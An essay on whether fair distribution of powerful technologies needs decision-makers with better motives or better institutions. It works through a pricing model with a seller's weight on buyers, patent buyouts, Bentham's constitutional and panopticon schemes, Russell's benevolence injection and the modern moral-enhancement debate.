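# Reforming self-interested decision-makers so that powerful technologies are shared fairly

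## Why decision-makers' motives affect who benefits from a technology

Laws, markets and habits all shape a technology's distribution, meaning who gets to use it, at what price and on what terms. For powerful technologies, the largest say often belongs to a few people and organisations, called decision-makers here, such as the holder of a drug patent, the board of a software company or the ministry that buys vaccines. Their interests usually overlap only partly with the public's. For example, a drug company earns nothing from patients who cannot afford its medicine, and a minister gets no votes from people in other countries.

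Ethics and economics offer two broad remedies. The first is value change, which means altering what decision-makers want by teaching, persuasion, selection or even biology. An ethics course for pharmaceutical executives is an attempt at this. The second is institutional design, which means altering the rules, payments, penalties and powers that decision-makers face, whatever they want. A legal cap on drug prices is an example. Some measures are both. A company charter that reserves a board seat for someone with a record of public service is institutional design that works by selecting for values.

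### Three claims and two kinds of reform

Arguments over these remedies tend to run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The necessity claim is that a technology will not reach people fairly until those who control it care about everyone's welfare. One good counterexample would refute it, such as a medicine that reached poor patients while its makers remained as attached to profit as before. The sufficiency claim is that once decision-makers do care, fair distribution follows. A counterexample would be a powerful and sincere altruist who left people worse off, perhaps through bad judgement or because less scrupulous rivals took over the market. The replacement claim is that institutional design can secure fair distribution without any change in values. It is the hardest of the three to test, because the people who design, fund and enforce institutions have motives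 too. Someone can also reject the necessity claim without accepting the replacement claim, since a fair outcome among selfish people shows that such outcomes are possible but not whether rules can secure them reliably.

"Utilitarian reform" has a related ambiguity. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or rule is the one that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone equally. A reformer might try to turn decision-makers into utilitarians, as Bertrand Russell imagined doing with an injection of benevolence. Or a reformer might use utilitarianism to choose institutions for people who are not utilitarians and never will be, as Jeremy Bentham did in designing government. These projects differ because utilitarianism is a standard for judging conduct and does not prescribe a motive. A firm that sells a cheap vaccine purely for the money meets that standard, while a devoted utilitarian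 who miscalculates may not. A utilitarian could even conclude that decision-makers should not think like utilitarians, if ordinary ambition under good rules would produce more welfare.

### What counts as a fair distribution

Whether a distribution is fair depends on the principle of justice used to judge it. Utilitarianism, for example, gives no weight to equality of well-being for its own sake. *The Equality Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023), a chapter of an online textbook sympathetic to utilitarianism, compares a population of 1,000 people who all have a well-being of 45 with one in which 500 people have 80 and 500 have 20. Total well-being is 45,000 in the equal population and 50,000 in the unequal one, so a utilitarian prefers the unequal one.

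An extra dollar does less for a person the more that person already has, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. A common model has well-being rise with the logarithm of income, so a small gain is worth the gain divided by the recipient's income. An extra dollar is then worth 100 times as much to someone with an income of $1,000 a year as to someone with $100,000. The ratio is somewhat smaller for large transfers. Moving $1,000 a year from the richer person to the poorer one doubles the poorer person's income and cuts the richer person's by 1%, and the poorer person gains about 69 times as much well-being as the richer person loses.

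Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, compares grants using a logarithmic formula in which a dollar for someone earning $500 a year counts for about 100 times as much as a dollar for someone earning $50,000. *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025) sets out the formula.

The figure of 100 is an assumption, though, and it may be low. Economists let the value of an extra dollar fall in proportion to income raised to some power. The logarithmic case sets that power at 1.0, which is also the value that British officials use under HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026). The same guidance cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5, which would make the poorer person's dollar worth about 400 or 1,000 times as much. Coefficient Giving acknowledges credible arguments that the logarithm gives high incomes too much weight,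 and others that it gives them too little. It is more certain that an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person. In *Utilitarianism Is a Form of Egalitarianism*, Venkatesh (2025) reviews studies in which reported well-being and health both rise with income, but by less and less. Venkatesh treats these studies as suggestive, since people can misjudge their own well-being and health is only one part of it. Venkatesh also cites evidence that people fare worse when they are poor relative to those around them, which gives utilitarians a separate reason to dislike large gaps in wealth.

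Prioritarians, who follow the British philosopher Derek Parfit, go further. They hold that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is, though theories vary on how much more. If each person's well-being is counted at its square root, the two populations of 1,000 come out equal, and a steeper weighting favours the equal one. The American philosopher John Rawls proposed a stricter test, the difference principle, which judges social arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them. Applied to well-being, it would favour the population whose worst-off members are at 45 over the one where they are at 20, whatever the totals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out, however, that Rawls meant the principle to apply to "primary goods" such as income and opportunities. All of these standards favour getting an essential medicine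 to poor people who lack it, but they differ in how much benefit to everyone else is worth giving up to do so.

### A seller who cares about buyers

A simple pricing example shows what a decision-maker's motives can change. One firm controls a technology that costs it 20 per unit to make, and people buy 100 − p units at a price of p. The firm's profit is therefore (p − 20)(100 − p), which is largest at a price of 60. At that price it sells 40 units and earns 40 on each, for a total profit of 1,600.

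Buyers gain too, because most of them would have paid more than 60. The keenest buyer would have paid almost 100 and gains nearly 40, while the last buyer gains almost nothing. The average gain is 20, which makes 800 over 40 units. If the price were 20 instead, 80 people would buy one unit each and gain 40 on average, or 3,200 in total, and the firm would make no profit.

Now suppose that the firm cares about buyers to some degree. Let w be the weight it puts on a dollar of their gains compared with a dollar of its own profit. It then chooses the price that maximises

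(p − 20)(100 − p) + w(100 − p)²/2,

where the last term is w times the buyers' gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives 120 − 2p − w(100 − p) = 0, and so

p = (120 − 100w)/(2 − w).

With w = 0 the price is 60. With w = 0.5 it is about 46.7, and with w = 1 it falls to 20, the cost of production.

| Seller's weight on buyers | Price | Units sold | Seller's profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
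| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 0.1 | 57.9 | 42.1 | 1,596 | 886 | 2,482 |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 1,422 | 1,422 | 2,844 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 0, with a lump sum of 1,601 | 20 | 80 | 1,601 | 1,599 | 3,200 |

The first small increase in concern for buyers helps them much more than it costs the firm. Moving from w = 0 to w = 0.1 costs the firm about 4 and brings buyers about 86, because near the profit-maximising price the extra sales almost make up for the lower margin. In *What Do Shareholders Want?*, Ericson (2024) shows that this formula is a special case of a general rule. In the later journal version, Ericson applies the rule to American grocery chains and estimates that a weight of 0.1 would cost them about 1% of their profits before fixed costs and bring shoppers roughly 20 times as much as the chains lose.

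In autumn 2023 Ericson asked a roughly representative sample of Americans to imagine voting as shareholders, and offered each of them eight choices between higher profits and lower prices. The median answer among the 436 people in the analysis implied a preferred weight of 0.44, which would bring the price in the example down to about 48.7. Among people who owned stock the median was 0.27. Only 7% of respondents wanted firms to maximise profit alone. No money was at stake, and people may be more generous in a survey than with their own dividends. When Ericson asked what would win a real shareholder vote, the median guess was a weight of only about 0.02. If the respondents were right about both their own preferences and the outcome of a real vote, many owners already have broader motives than the ones their companies act on, and the problem is how companies translate owners' wishes into prices.

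Ownership also matters because mild altruism has less effect on what an owner wants when the owner holds a larger share of the company. In Ericson's model, the weight an owner wants the company to put on buyers' gains, relative to profit, is (γ + θ)/(α + θ). Here α is the owner's share of the company, γ is the share of buyers' gains that the owner personally enjoys, and θ is how much the owner cares about other people's welfare relative to their own. A mildly benevolent person with a θ of 0.01 would give up $1 to bring others $100. If we ignore what this person buys from the company, so that γ is 0, then with a thousandth of the shares they want a weight of about 0.91 and a price near 27, since almost all of the lost profit would have gone to other people. A founder with the same benevolence and half the shares wants a weight of about 0.02 and a price of 59.6.

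The people who set prices do not have to share the owners' concern for buyers. Ericson shows that owners could pay a manager a share of profits plus a smaller share of buyers' gains. In the example, a manager paid 1% of profits and 0.5% of buyers' gains would choose a price of 46.7 out of self-interest alone. The owners' values still shape the price through the manager's pay contract.

### Paying a seller who does not care

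A payment can also bring the price down to 20, even if the seller has no benevolence. Suppose a buyers' association or a government offers the firm a lump sum of 1,601 on condition that it charges 20. The firm earns nothing on each unit, but the lump sum is 1 more than it could earn otherwise, so even a firm with w = 0 accepts. It sells 80 units, as a firm with w = 1 would. If the buyers pay the lump sum themselves, they keep 1,599 of their gains, about twice the 800 they had at a price of 60. Any sum between 1,600 and 2,400 leaves both sides better off than they were at that price.

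Paying the seller leads to the same price and number of people served as full benevolence (w = 1), but a paid seller keeps its profit, whereas a fully benevolent one gives it all up. This difference matters to a utilitarian if the seller's owners are much richer than the people who fund the payment. However, a firm that earns no profit cannot recover what it spent on inventing the product, a cost that the example leaves out.

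Economists have worked out a version of this bargain for patents. In *Patent Buy-Outs*, Kremer (1997) proposed that governments buy patents and put most of them in the public domain, so that competition, rather than a promise from the seller, would lower the price. The French government did this in 1839 with the daguerreotype, an early form of photography. In an example from Cowen and Tabarrok's textbook, the patent on an HIV medicine is worth $800 million to its owner, and the government buys it for $850 million and cancels it.

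A self-interested seller has an incentive to exaggerate what its patent is worth. *Patent Buyouts* (Kremer, 1998) proposes using an auction to estimate the patent's value to its owner. A few patents would actually be sold to the highest bidder to give bidders a reason to bid honestly, though Kremer conceded that they might collude. Governments would pay more than this private value, marking it up by the typical ratio of an invention's social value to its private value. Kremer had earlier put that ratio at perhaps two, which is also the ratio in the example, 3,200 to 1,600. Paying 3,200 would give the inventor the entire gain from this product, in the hope of encouraging other inventions that no one would otherwise make.

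### What the example leaves out

All of these sums are in dollars, and a person's willingness to pay depends on income as well as need. Suppose the product is a medicine. Someone who earns $100,000 a year would pay $90 for it to clear up a mild allergy a little sooner. Someone who earns $1,000 a year will die without it and can raise only $15. At a price of $20, the first person buys it and the second cannot. This is the best possible result under the arithmetic above, because the medicine costs $20 to make and the second person would pay less than that. With logarithmic utility, however, $15 is as large a sacrifice for the poorer person as $1,500 is for the richer one. A utilitarian would therefore supply the medicine below cost or free, and prioritarians and Rawlsians would agree more strongly.

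So a seller with w = 1 is a utilitarian only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Economists widely use criteria that add up willingness to pay, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, these are typically biased towards the rich. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) describes a gap between economic theory, where utilitarianism dominates, and applied work, which often uses monetary measures instead.

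Someone also has to be willing to pay the lump sum. Split among 80 buyers, it comes to about 20 each, but every buyer gets the lower price whether or not they contribute, so each has a reason to let the others pay. A government can solve this problem by taxing people. If the taxpayers are also the buyers, they don't have to be benevolent to support the scheme, because together they gain more than they pay. If the people who need the technology are poor and live in another country, the payer spends 1,601 and receives none of the benefits counted in the example. The seller can still be selfish, but the payer has to care about those people or have some other reason to help them.

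## Bentham's plan to make rulers' interests match their duty

The pricing example does not explain why government officials, who have interests of their own, would spend public money on cheaper goods for buyers rather than on their own friends. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), a founder of utilitarianism, spent much of his later life on this problem. His answer was the *Constitutional Code*, a design for an entire state. He published its first volume in 1830 and died with the rest unfinished. He intended the code for any country, on the assumption that officials would care mainly about themselves. If it worked, it would show that the replacement claim holds for government as a whole.

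### What government is for and what rulers do

Bentham begins *The Greatest Happiness of the Greatest Number*, the introduction to the Code, with the greatest-happiness principle. It holds that the purpose of government is the greatest happiness of all the members of a community or, where their happiness conflicts, of the greatest number. His self-preference principle holds that people actually always do what they believe at the time will add most to their own happiness, whatever the effect on everyone else. Together, the two principles imply that rulers will govern for their own benefit.

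Bentham proposed to align rulers' interests with their duty, so that they would gain by serving the public and lose by neglecting it. The obstacle was what he called "sinister interest", an interest of rulers or some other group that is served at the community's expense. He saw two ways to overcome it. If a minister wants to give a contract to a cousin, for example, the law can counter the temptation with a stronger interest, such as avoiding dismissal, or it can remove the minister's power to choose the contractor.

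Neither reward nor punishment works on an absolute monarch, because he already commands everything and nobody is in a position to punish him. Bentham concluded that no monarchy could be a good form of government.

Bentham's evidence for self-preference was partly historical and partly a thought experiment. He thought that if every adult looked after only one other person and left his own welfare entirely to that person, the species would die out within months. This supports the view that people must mostly look after themselves, but not that they put themselves first whenever interests conflict. Bentham didn't need the stronger claim, because he argued that self-preference would still be the right basis for a constitution if it held for only a bare majority of rulers' actions.

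The Scottish philosopher David Hume had made a similar argument in the essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). His maxim was that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave", although he admitted that not everyone is one. He argued that honour restrains people much less when they act in a party than when they act alone, because their own side will approve of whatever helps it. An assembly also decides by majority, so if most of its members follow their self-interest, it acts as if they all did. The maxim is less attractive if treating honest people as knaves makes them less honest, an effect now known as crowding out.

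### A jailer who pays for deaths

Bentham had worked out a small version of this scheme for a prison four decades earlier. His *Panopticon* (1791), a series of letters written in Russia, described a circular building in which an inspector at the centre could watch every cell. The French philosopher Michel Foucault later made the building famous as an image of surveillance. Weinreich points out in *Panopticon, Inc* (2021) that Foucault never mentioned that Bentham insisted on a private contractor to run the prison, although the contract and its profits were essential to the plan.

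The contract would go to whoever offered the government the best terms. The contractor would keep the profits of the prisoners' labour and hold the post for life unless a court found serious misconduct. Bentham compared this reward to the monopoly that a patent gives an inventor. In return, the contractor would have to publish his accounts on oath. Other manufacturers could then see his profits and would offer the government better terms for the next prison.

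A contractor with these powers might let prisoners starve if they could not earn their keep. Bentham did not really expect this, but he thought the law should treat everyone as the "greatest knaves and villains" imaginable, even though a judge should presume people honest. He therefore guaranteed every prisoner plenty of bread and water and gave the contractor a financial reason to keep prisoners alive.

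Suppose the prison holds 300 people and one in twenty would normally die in a year, which makes 15 deaths. The government gives the contractor £10 for each expected death, or £150. At the end of the year he pays back £10 for every prisoner who has actually died, and Bentham suggested charging for escapes too. If d prisoners die, the contractor's gain in pounds is

10(15 − d).

With 10 deaths the contractor is £50 better off, and with 20 he is £50 worse off. The initial £150 makes the contract acceptable, but his reason to take care comes from the £10 charge for each death. Even if he thinks only of money, he will spend up to £10 to prevent a death that would otherwise be certain, or up to £1 on a treatment that lowers a prisoner's risk of dying by ten percentage points. The charge serves the same purpose as the weight w in the pricing example, and the government can choose its size. Bentham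 suggested a charge of £20 to satisfy anyone who still distrusted the contractor. Nobody would have to judge the contractor's character or decide whether better care could have saved a particular prisoner.

The charge matters most for prisoners who are too old or ill to work, since a contractor already has a reason to look after a profitable worker. But it covers only deaths and escapes, so if disease leaves a prisoner disabled, the contractor loses only that prisoner's labour. The expected death rate also has to be roughly right. Bentham thought one death in ten would be a good result in the jails of his day, and at that rate the contractor would owe £300 after receiving £150.

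Bentham did not try to protect prisoners' incomes either. The contractor could pay them little, because they could not work for anyone else, and then overcharge them for any food or drink beyond the basic ration. Bentham regarded this as part of the punishment. He later negotiated more generous terms. According to *The Rationale of Punishment*, a treatise that editors assembled from his manuscripts, prisoners would have received a quarter of the profits of their labour. The government would have paid £12 a year for each of 1,000 convicts, plus about £1 10s in interest on the land and building. At the time, a convict in Australia cost it £37.

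Bentham preferred a selfish contractor to a public-spirited magistrate because he was sure the contractor would pursue profit. A magistrate might enjoy using his power, or might rather see a plan fail in his own hands than succeed in someone else's.

### Publicity, elections, pay and liability

In the Code, Bentham set out to control a whole government in the same spirit, and publicity came first. He described the public as a "Public Opinion Tribunal", an informal court whose main penalty is disgrace. This court works only if someone finds out what an official has done, then records and publishes it, so that readers can judge it and make their judgement known. Schofield (2006) explains in *Utility and Democracy* that Bentham thought newspapers did this best because they appeared regularly. Bentham ranked the editor of a popular paper second in importance only to the prime minister. To protect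 critics, he would have let officials sue only over accusations that were false and made dishonestly or recklessly.

The public can judge badly, though. Bentham believed sex between men did no harm, but he knew disclosure could ruin a man's life, so he favored secrecy in such cases. He also worried about prejudices that serve rulers, such as the belief that people with crowns and titles must be wise. He thought these could be harder to defeat than corruption, because a corrupt supporter will change sides when his interest changes, while a sincere one may not.

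Elections give public opinion legal force. Bentham's *Plan of Parliamentary Reform* (1817) called for a much wider franchise, annual elections, a secret ballot and fines for absent members of Parliament, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015). Annual elections let voters remove a representative who betrays them before he can profit from it for long. The secret ballot is an exception to Bentham's principle of publicity, because a landlord or employer who can see how people vote can punish them for it.

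Under Bentham's plan for officials' pay, candidates for a post would first pass a public examination. Those who qualified would then compete by offering to accept a lower salary, or even to pay for the post. Bentham thought a low bid would save money and was evidence that the candidate liked the work. But it could equally be evidence of a private income, and a rich official may have little in common with poor voters.

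Low pay also weakens the threat of dismissal. Suppose an official can take a bribe of £300 with a one-in-four chance of discovery. If bidding has pushed the salary down to what the official could earn elsewhere, losing the post costs almost nothing, and the bribe is worth taking. Personal liability can provide the missing deterrent. If an official who is caught must return the bribe and pay a fine of F, the expected gain from the bribe is £225 and the expected fine is F/4, so the fine must exceed £900 to deter someone who thinks only of money. Many officials could not pay that much. Bentham made officials liable to punishment and compensation claims as well as dismissal. He also preferred to give each office to one person, since the members of a board can blame one another.

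### How Bentham came to distrust rulers

Bentham treated jailers as knaves before he treated ministers that way. In 1776 he blamed the state of English law on lawyers' muddled thinking and deference to authority, as well as their interest in fees, and for decades he expected rulers to welcome good advice. His attempt to build the panopticon tested that expectation. Parliament authorised a new prison in 1794, but Earl Spencer opposed a site at Battersea, other landholders one near Woolwich, and the Grosvenor family one near their London house. Bentham finally bought land at Millbank in 1799, though he thought it too small. In 1803 he learned that the home secretary had cited the judges' lack of enthusiasm and did not expect the prime minister to provide the money. Bentham suspected the Grosvenors' influence instead.

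The delays went on for years. The Fortnightly Review quotes a June 1810 speech in which the law reformer Samuel Romilly complained to the House of Commons that the government had bought the land at great expense and done nothing effective with it. The government closed the matter in 1812 and later paid Bentham £23,000 in compensation.

Schofield suggests it is plausible, though not certain, that Bentham's experience with the panopticon gave him the idea of sinister interest. Bentham used the phrase in 1797, while complaining about landowners who blocked building sites. From 1804 he used it regularly, at first to explain why lawyers defended slow and obscure procedures that brought them fees, and later to explain the conduct of politicians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also names the Scottish writer James Mill as an influence. Mill met Bentham in 1808 and encouraged him to return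 to political reform.

After the prison failed, Bentham still placed his hopes in rulers. In 1811 he offered to write a legal code for President James Madison of the United States, and a few years later he made a similar offer to Tsar Alexander I of Russia. The tsar thanked him and sent a ring, which Bentham returned in its unopened packet. As late as July 1817 he thought that a monarchy could adopt his criminal and civil codes without changing its constitution. By April 1818 he had decided that this was impossible. From then on, he believed that reformers had to change who held power before they could expect good laws.

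### Can self-interest carry the whole argument?

James Mill turned these ideas into a short deduction in his essay *Government* (1820). He argued that people want what others' labour produces, and that power over others is a way to get it. Anyone with such power will therefore exploit it without limit unless something stops them. This rules out unchecked kings and aristocrats. The whole people cannot govern directly, because they would have no time for anything else, so they need representatives strong enough to check the government. Frequent elections keep the representatives' interests close to the voters'.

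Mill then argued that women did not need the vote, because their interests were included in those of their fathers or husbands. This is hard to reconcile with his own premise, which implies that men have every reason to use their power over women for their own benefit. Bentham objected to the exclusion, although in public he was willing to put off votes for women until all men had them.

The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked Mill's essay in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1829. He argued that the claim that people always follow their self-interest is false if "self-interest" means selfishness, and true but useless for prediction if it means whatever they happen to want. He added that rulers also want to be admired, and that some absolute monarchs had governed tolerably well. He also used Mill's premise against Mill's conclusion. If people always follow their self-interest, then elected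 representatives, who are rulers themselves, would vote to extend their own terms, and a poor majority would plunder the rich. Macaulay thought that a science of government had to start from history and observation.

Macaulay's complaint that "self-interest" is ambiguous damages Mill's deduction more than Bentham's design. Bentham had noticed the ambiguity, and he counted sympathy among the sources of pleasure. A designer can work with the rougher claim that most officials respond to money, office and reputation most of the time, although how strongly they respond is an empirical question. Macaulay's point about representatives is harder to answer. A court may forbid them to extend their terms, but this works only if someone has a reason to obey the court.

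Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, accepted that Macaulay had found a real weakness in his father's approach. *Utilitarianism* (1861) argued that laws and social arrangements should bring each person's interest as close as possible to the interest of the whole, and that education and public opinion should teach people to connect their own happiness with everyone's good. Like Hume, he held in *Considerations on Representative Government*, published the same year, that constitutions should assume that people in power will abuse it. But he also asked what good rules of procedure could do in a country where witnesses usually lie and judges take bribes. He wanted both institutional design and value change, because institutions depend on the habits of the people who operate them.

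Bentham's position was closer to this than the self-preference principle suggests. He thought governments could use history books, novels and plays to teach people to take pleasure in benevolence, but he did not assume in his constitutional plans that such lessons had worked.

Bentham's devices give an official no reason to refuse a large bribe if he is certain that nobody will find out. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) whether reason itself could supply one. He found it rational to pursue one's own greatest happiness and also rational to pursue everyone's. Where the two conflict, he found no way to settle the matter without assuming something like a God who rewards duty. He also reviewed the earthly incentives to do one's duty, including legal penalties, other people's opinions and a clear conscience, and concluded that no actual society made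 duty and interest coincide completely. Better institutions can make such conflicts rarer, and a good upbringing may lead the official to refuse the bribe anyway. But if Sidgwick is right, philosophers cannot prove to a determined egoist that taking it is irrational.

### Why would selfish rulers adopt the Code?

Bentham's theory also does not easily explain how the Code could be adopted. The self-preference principle implies that rulers who profit from bad government will refuse a constitution that takes those profits away. In 1814 he suggested one way around this to the governor of Pennsylvania. He predicted that once one government had published laws with a reason attached to each, other rulers would be ashamed to issue laws without reasons. But shame influences rulers only if they already care what the public thinks, and Bentham came to see that many rulers could prevent the public from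 learning much.

Fear is a stronger motive in his scheme. Bentham warned that Britain risked revolution without parliamentary reform, and a selfish ruler may well give up some power to avoid losing all of it. In 1832, around the time of his death, Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which took seats away from many small boroughs that rich patrons controlled. The House of Lords let the bill pass after riots and after the king had agreed to appoint, if necessary, enough new peers to outvote the bill's opponents. Parliament therefore reformed itself under pressure, without its members having to adopt utilitarian views first. But they conceded much less than Bentham wanted. Most men still could not vote, the secret ballot came only in 1872, and annual elections never came.

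Someone also has to draft the reforms and campaign for them before there is any reward for doing so. Bentham said he wanted the greatest happiness of everyone because it would add most to his own, and he cited his enormous labour on the Code as proof. His conduct fits the self-preference principle only if pleasure in other people's happiness counts as self-interest. Most people would call a reformer benevolent if he felt that pleasure strongly enough to work for decades. The Code may work with ordinarily selfish people once it exists, but creating it depended on Bentham's unusual motives.

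Even if Bentham's Code worked fully, it would align rulers' interests only with those of the people who can remove them. How far a ruler must serve the public depends partly on how many supporters he needs to stay in office. Bentham wanted that number to be as large as possible, but people abroad would not count toward it. Poor patients in other countries would still depend on whether voters cared about them, and the Code gives voters no new reason to care.

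## Russell's benevolence injection and the case for moral enhancement

In *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell considered a drug that would make rulers benevolent. The drug would change their motives, whereas Bentham left people's motives alone and tried to change what they stood to gain. Russell was replying to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, whose *Daedalus or Science and the Future* (1923) predicted that people would one day grow babies outside the womb and control their passions through physiology. Haldane saw hope for the future only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers". He expected science to force this adjustment by making injustices too terrible to bear, and believed that modern war was already pushing nations towards a common government.

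### Power, gain and rivalry

Russell argued that science lets those in power achieve their purposes more fully, so its value depends on those purposes. He judged that the purposes of the powerful in his day were "in the main evil" and concluded that science was doing harm.

This conclusion holds only if rulers are worse than selfish. Suppose that an invention halves the cost of production in the earlier pricing example, from 20 to 10. A seller who cares only about profit cuts the price from 60 to 55, which gives buyers about 213 in extra gains. With a fully benevolent seller, the invention would give them 850 in extra gains. Buyers gain much more in the second case, but the invention helps them in both. It would leave people worse off only if someone used it against them.

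Russell thought the powerful cared more about beating rivals than about getting richer. He compared big business to football, where two teams could score far more goals by cooperating but would no longer have a game. The two groups that divided the world's oil between them would likewise have made more money by combining. Suppose that each earns 100 and would earn 120 after a merger. A group that wants money would agree, but a group that wants to be ahead would gain nothing, because its lead is zero either way and the merger would end its chance of winning. Russell added that nationalism had turned ordinary citizens into supporters of these contests, which could end in war.

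He offered little evidence for this psychology, and rivalry can also help buyers when firms compete by cutting prices. But if he was right about some decision-makers, offering them money will not always work. An owner who is already rich and wants to defeat a competitor may refuse a lump sum that a profit-seeking seller would accept.

### The circle of kindness

Russell therefore asked whether anyone could strengthen people's kindly impulses directly. He assumed that these impulses had physical causes, perhaps in the glands. An international secret society of physiologists could then kidnap all the world's rulers on the same day and inject them with benevolence. The French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, would suddenly wish German miners well, and the British statesman Lord Curzon would feel the same about Indian nationalists. Russell immediately raised an objection, which can be set out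 in steps:

1. Science will do more good than harm only if the people who control it are kind.
2. Physiologists may discover how to make people kind.
3. They will use the discovery to make rulers kind only if they are already kind themselves.
4. They are not kind enough. They would rather win "titles and fortunes" by injecting soldiers with ferocity.
5. Therefore the discovery will not make rulers kind, and science will go on doing harm.

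Premise 1 is a version of the necessity claim. Premise 4 is a sweeping judgement about physiologists, but the plan needs only a few exceptions. A handful with motives as unusual as Bentham's could, in principle, make every ruler kind.

Keeping the rulers kind would be harder, because the inventors' kindness would not protect anyone from later administrators who might want something else from the drug. Russell observed that reformers expect people like themselves to run their reforms, but that a reform, once achieved, "is handed over to the average citizen". He expected that if eugenics, the selective breeding of people, were adopted, the average official's preferences would prevail over those of the scientists who had proposed it. He also imagined a state that used injections to give the children of the powerful a disposition to command and workers' children a disposition to obey.

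Premise 3 faces a different challenge, because selfish people might also have reasons to use the drug. Two hostile rulers could agree to take it together to save the cost of their armies. Each would prefer that only the other took it, so each would have doctors watch the other take it. However, rulers who enjoy the contest itself would refuse, so much of the support for premise 3 comes from Russell's view of rivalry.

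Russell gave an example of good conduct that was profitable. He recalled reading somewhere that early Quaker shopkeepers refused to haggle because they considered it a lie to ask for more than they would accept. Customers found fixed prices so convenient that the shopkeepers grew rich. Russell argued that nobody had been shrewd enough to try this for profit. But once the Quakers had shown it worked, a selfish shopkeeper could copy them without becoming any more honest.

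### World government as a fallback

Russell did not expect the injection, so he put his remaining hope in a world government imposed by one group, "say the United States". He expected it to be cruel at first. But after several failed revolts, its subjects would give up resisting, and its rulers would become lazier and less tyrannical because they had no rivals left, even though their love of rivalry had not changed. A more thorough democracy might eventually follow.

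Bentham would have asked who could punish such rulers if they stayed cruel. The New Atlantis' *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* adds that rivalry might return once central control loosened. Russell also suggested that a world government might limit births among "subject races", so the state he described would not have treated everyone equally from the start. Russell himself remembered the "sterility" of the Roman Empire and ended by wondering whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

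### The modern argument

Philosophers now call Russell's idea moral enhancement. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defined it as a change that can be expected to leave a person with morally better motives than before. Training might achieve this, but most of the debate concerns drugs and genetic changes.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for these biomedical methods in a 2008 paper and in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argued that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, but people now have technologies that affect the whole planet. Great harm is easier to do than equally great good, and scientific progress gives more people the means of mass killing. Even if very few people want to use them, a large population will include some who do. Persson and Savulescu concluded that moral enhancement was urgent and that, if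 it ever became safe and effective, it should be compulsory.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the British philosopher John Harris disputed the claim about harm. He cited Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 helped stop a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu answered that such chances are rare, since a person can save hundreds of lives only when those lives are already under threat, whereas most drivers could drive into a crowd on any day.

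Persson and Savulescu's argument about catastrophe requires far more enhancement than Russell's plan did. If one in a million of the world's eight billion people would release a deadly virus given the chance, that is 8,000 people, and a treatment that reformed 99% of them would leave 80. Treating only rulers would hardly help. Fair distribution requires less, because a few decision-makers control many technologies and each one who becomes kinder may help some people. The argument is therefore not a strong reason to think that fair distribution requires enhancing everyone.

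Persson and Savulescu were also concerned about poverty. Many people believe they should do more for the world's poor but do not feel enough sympathy to act on that belief. Harris preferred education and better reasoning, which he thought had already greatly reduced racism. Persson and Savulescu replied that someone who knows what is right may still lack the motivation to do it, and that more knowledge will not provide that motivation.

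### What the drugs do

Persson and Savulescu admitted in 2011 that biomedical techniques were "not imminent" and might arrive too late. Evidence since then has weakened the case for oxytocin, a hormone that once looked like a promising candidate. Much of its reputation came from an experiment with the trust game, in which an investor chooses how much money to send to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to give back. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues found that investors sent more after taking oxytocin as a nasal spray.

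According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide*, a 2015 review counted six studies that had failed to repeat the result. The original experiment's senior author then helped plan a large replication and register its protocol in advance. In 2020 the team reported that the simple hypothesis that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

Two other findings proved fragile. One early study measured trust by whether participants sealed an envelope containing confidential information about themselves, and reported a very large effect of oxytocin. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) repeated the test twice and found no effect. Their results rule out a large effect but not a small one. In another experiment, 30 people judged emotions from 36 photographs of faces, and got about 27 right after oxytocin and 26 after a placebo. *Oxytocin-Trust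 Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* reports that a later meta-analysis found no effect on this test. A December 2025 review, *How factors of the therapeutic alliance interact with oxytocin neurotransmission in psychotherapy*, still describes the findings on trust and cooperation as sometimes contradictory.

Even a reliable effect on trust might not make distribution fairer. The original finding was about investors, who hand over money in the hope of getting more back. A decision-maker who controls a technology is more like the trustee, who has the money and chooses how much to share.

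Extra sympathy may also go to the wrong people. Kudlek (2021), in *On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism*, notes that several studies of oxytocin and serotonin reported stronger concern for a person's own group rather than for outsiders. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow similarly accepted that MDMA (ecstasy) encourages compassion, but argued that it would often make people behave worse when morality requires them to follow abstract principles or help distant strangers.

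Ericson's formula shows roughly how strong a drug would have to be. The mildly benevolent founder with half the shares barely lowered the price. For the company to charge 46.7, the founder must want the company to put a weight of 0.5 on buyers' gains. If θ is the founder's concern for other people relative to themselves, this requires θ/(0.5 + θ) = 0.5, so θ = 0.5. The founder would have to care about others half as much as about themselves, which is a much larger change than an investor becoming slightly more trusting.

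### Would better people be less free?

Harris objected that even an effective drug would take away the freedom to do wrong. He argued that "there is no virtue in doing what you must," because without this freedom good behaviour is no longer a choice.

Persson and Savulescu replied with a dilemma. If people can be free even though prior causes determine their choices, a drug that strengthens good motives leaves them as free as someone who is naturally kind. If freedom instead requires choices that prior causes do not settle, no drug can fully control a free person.

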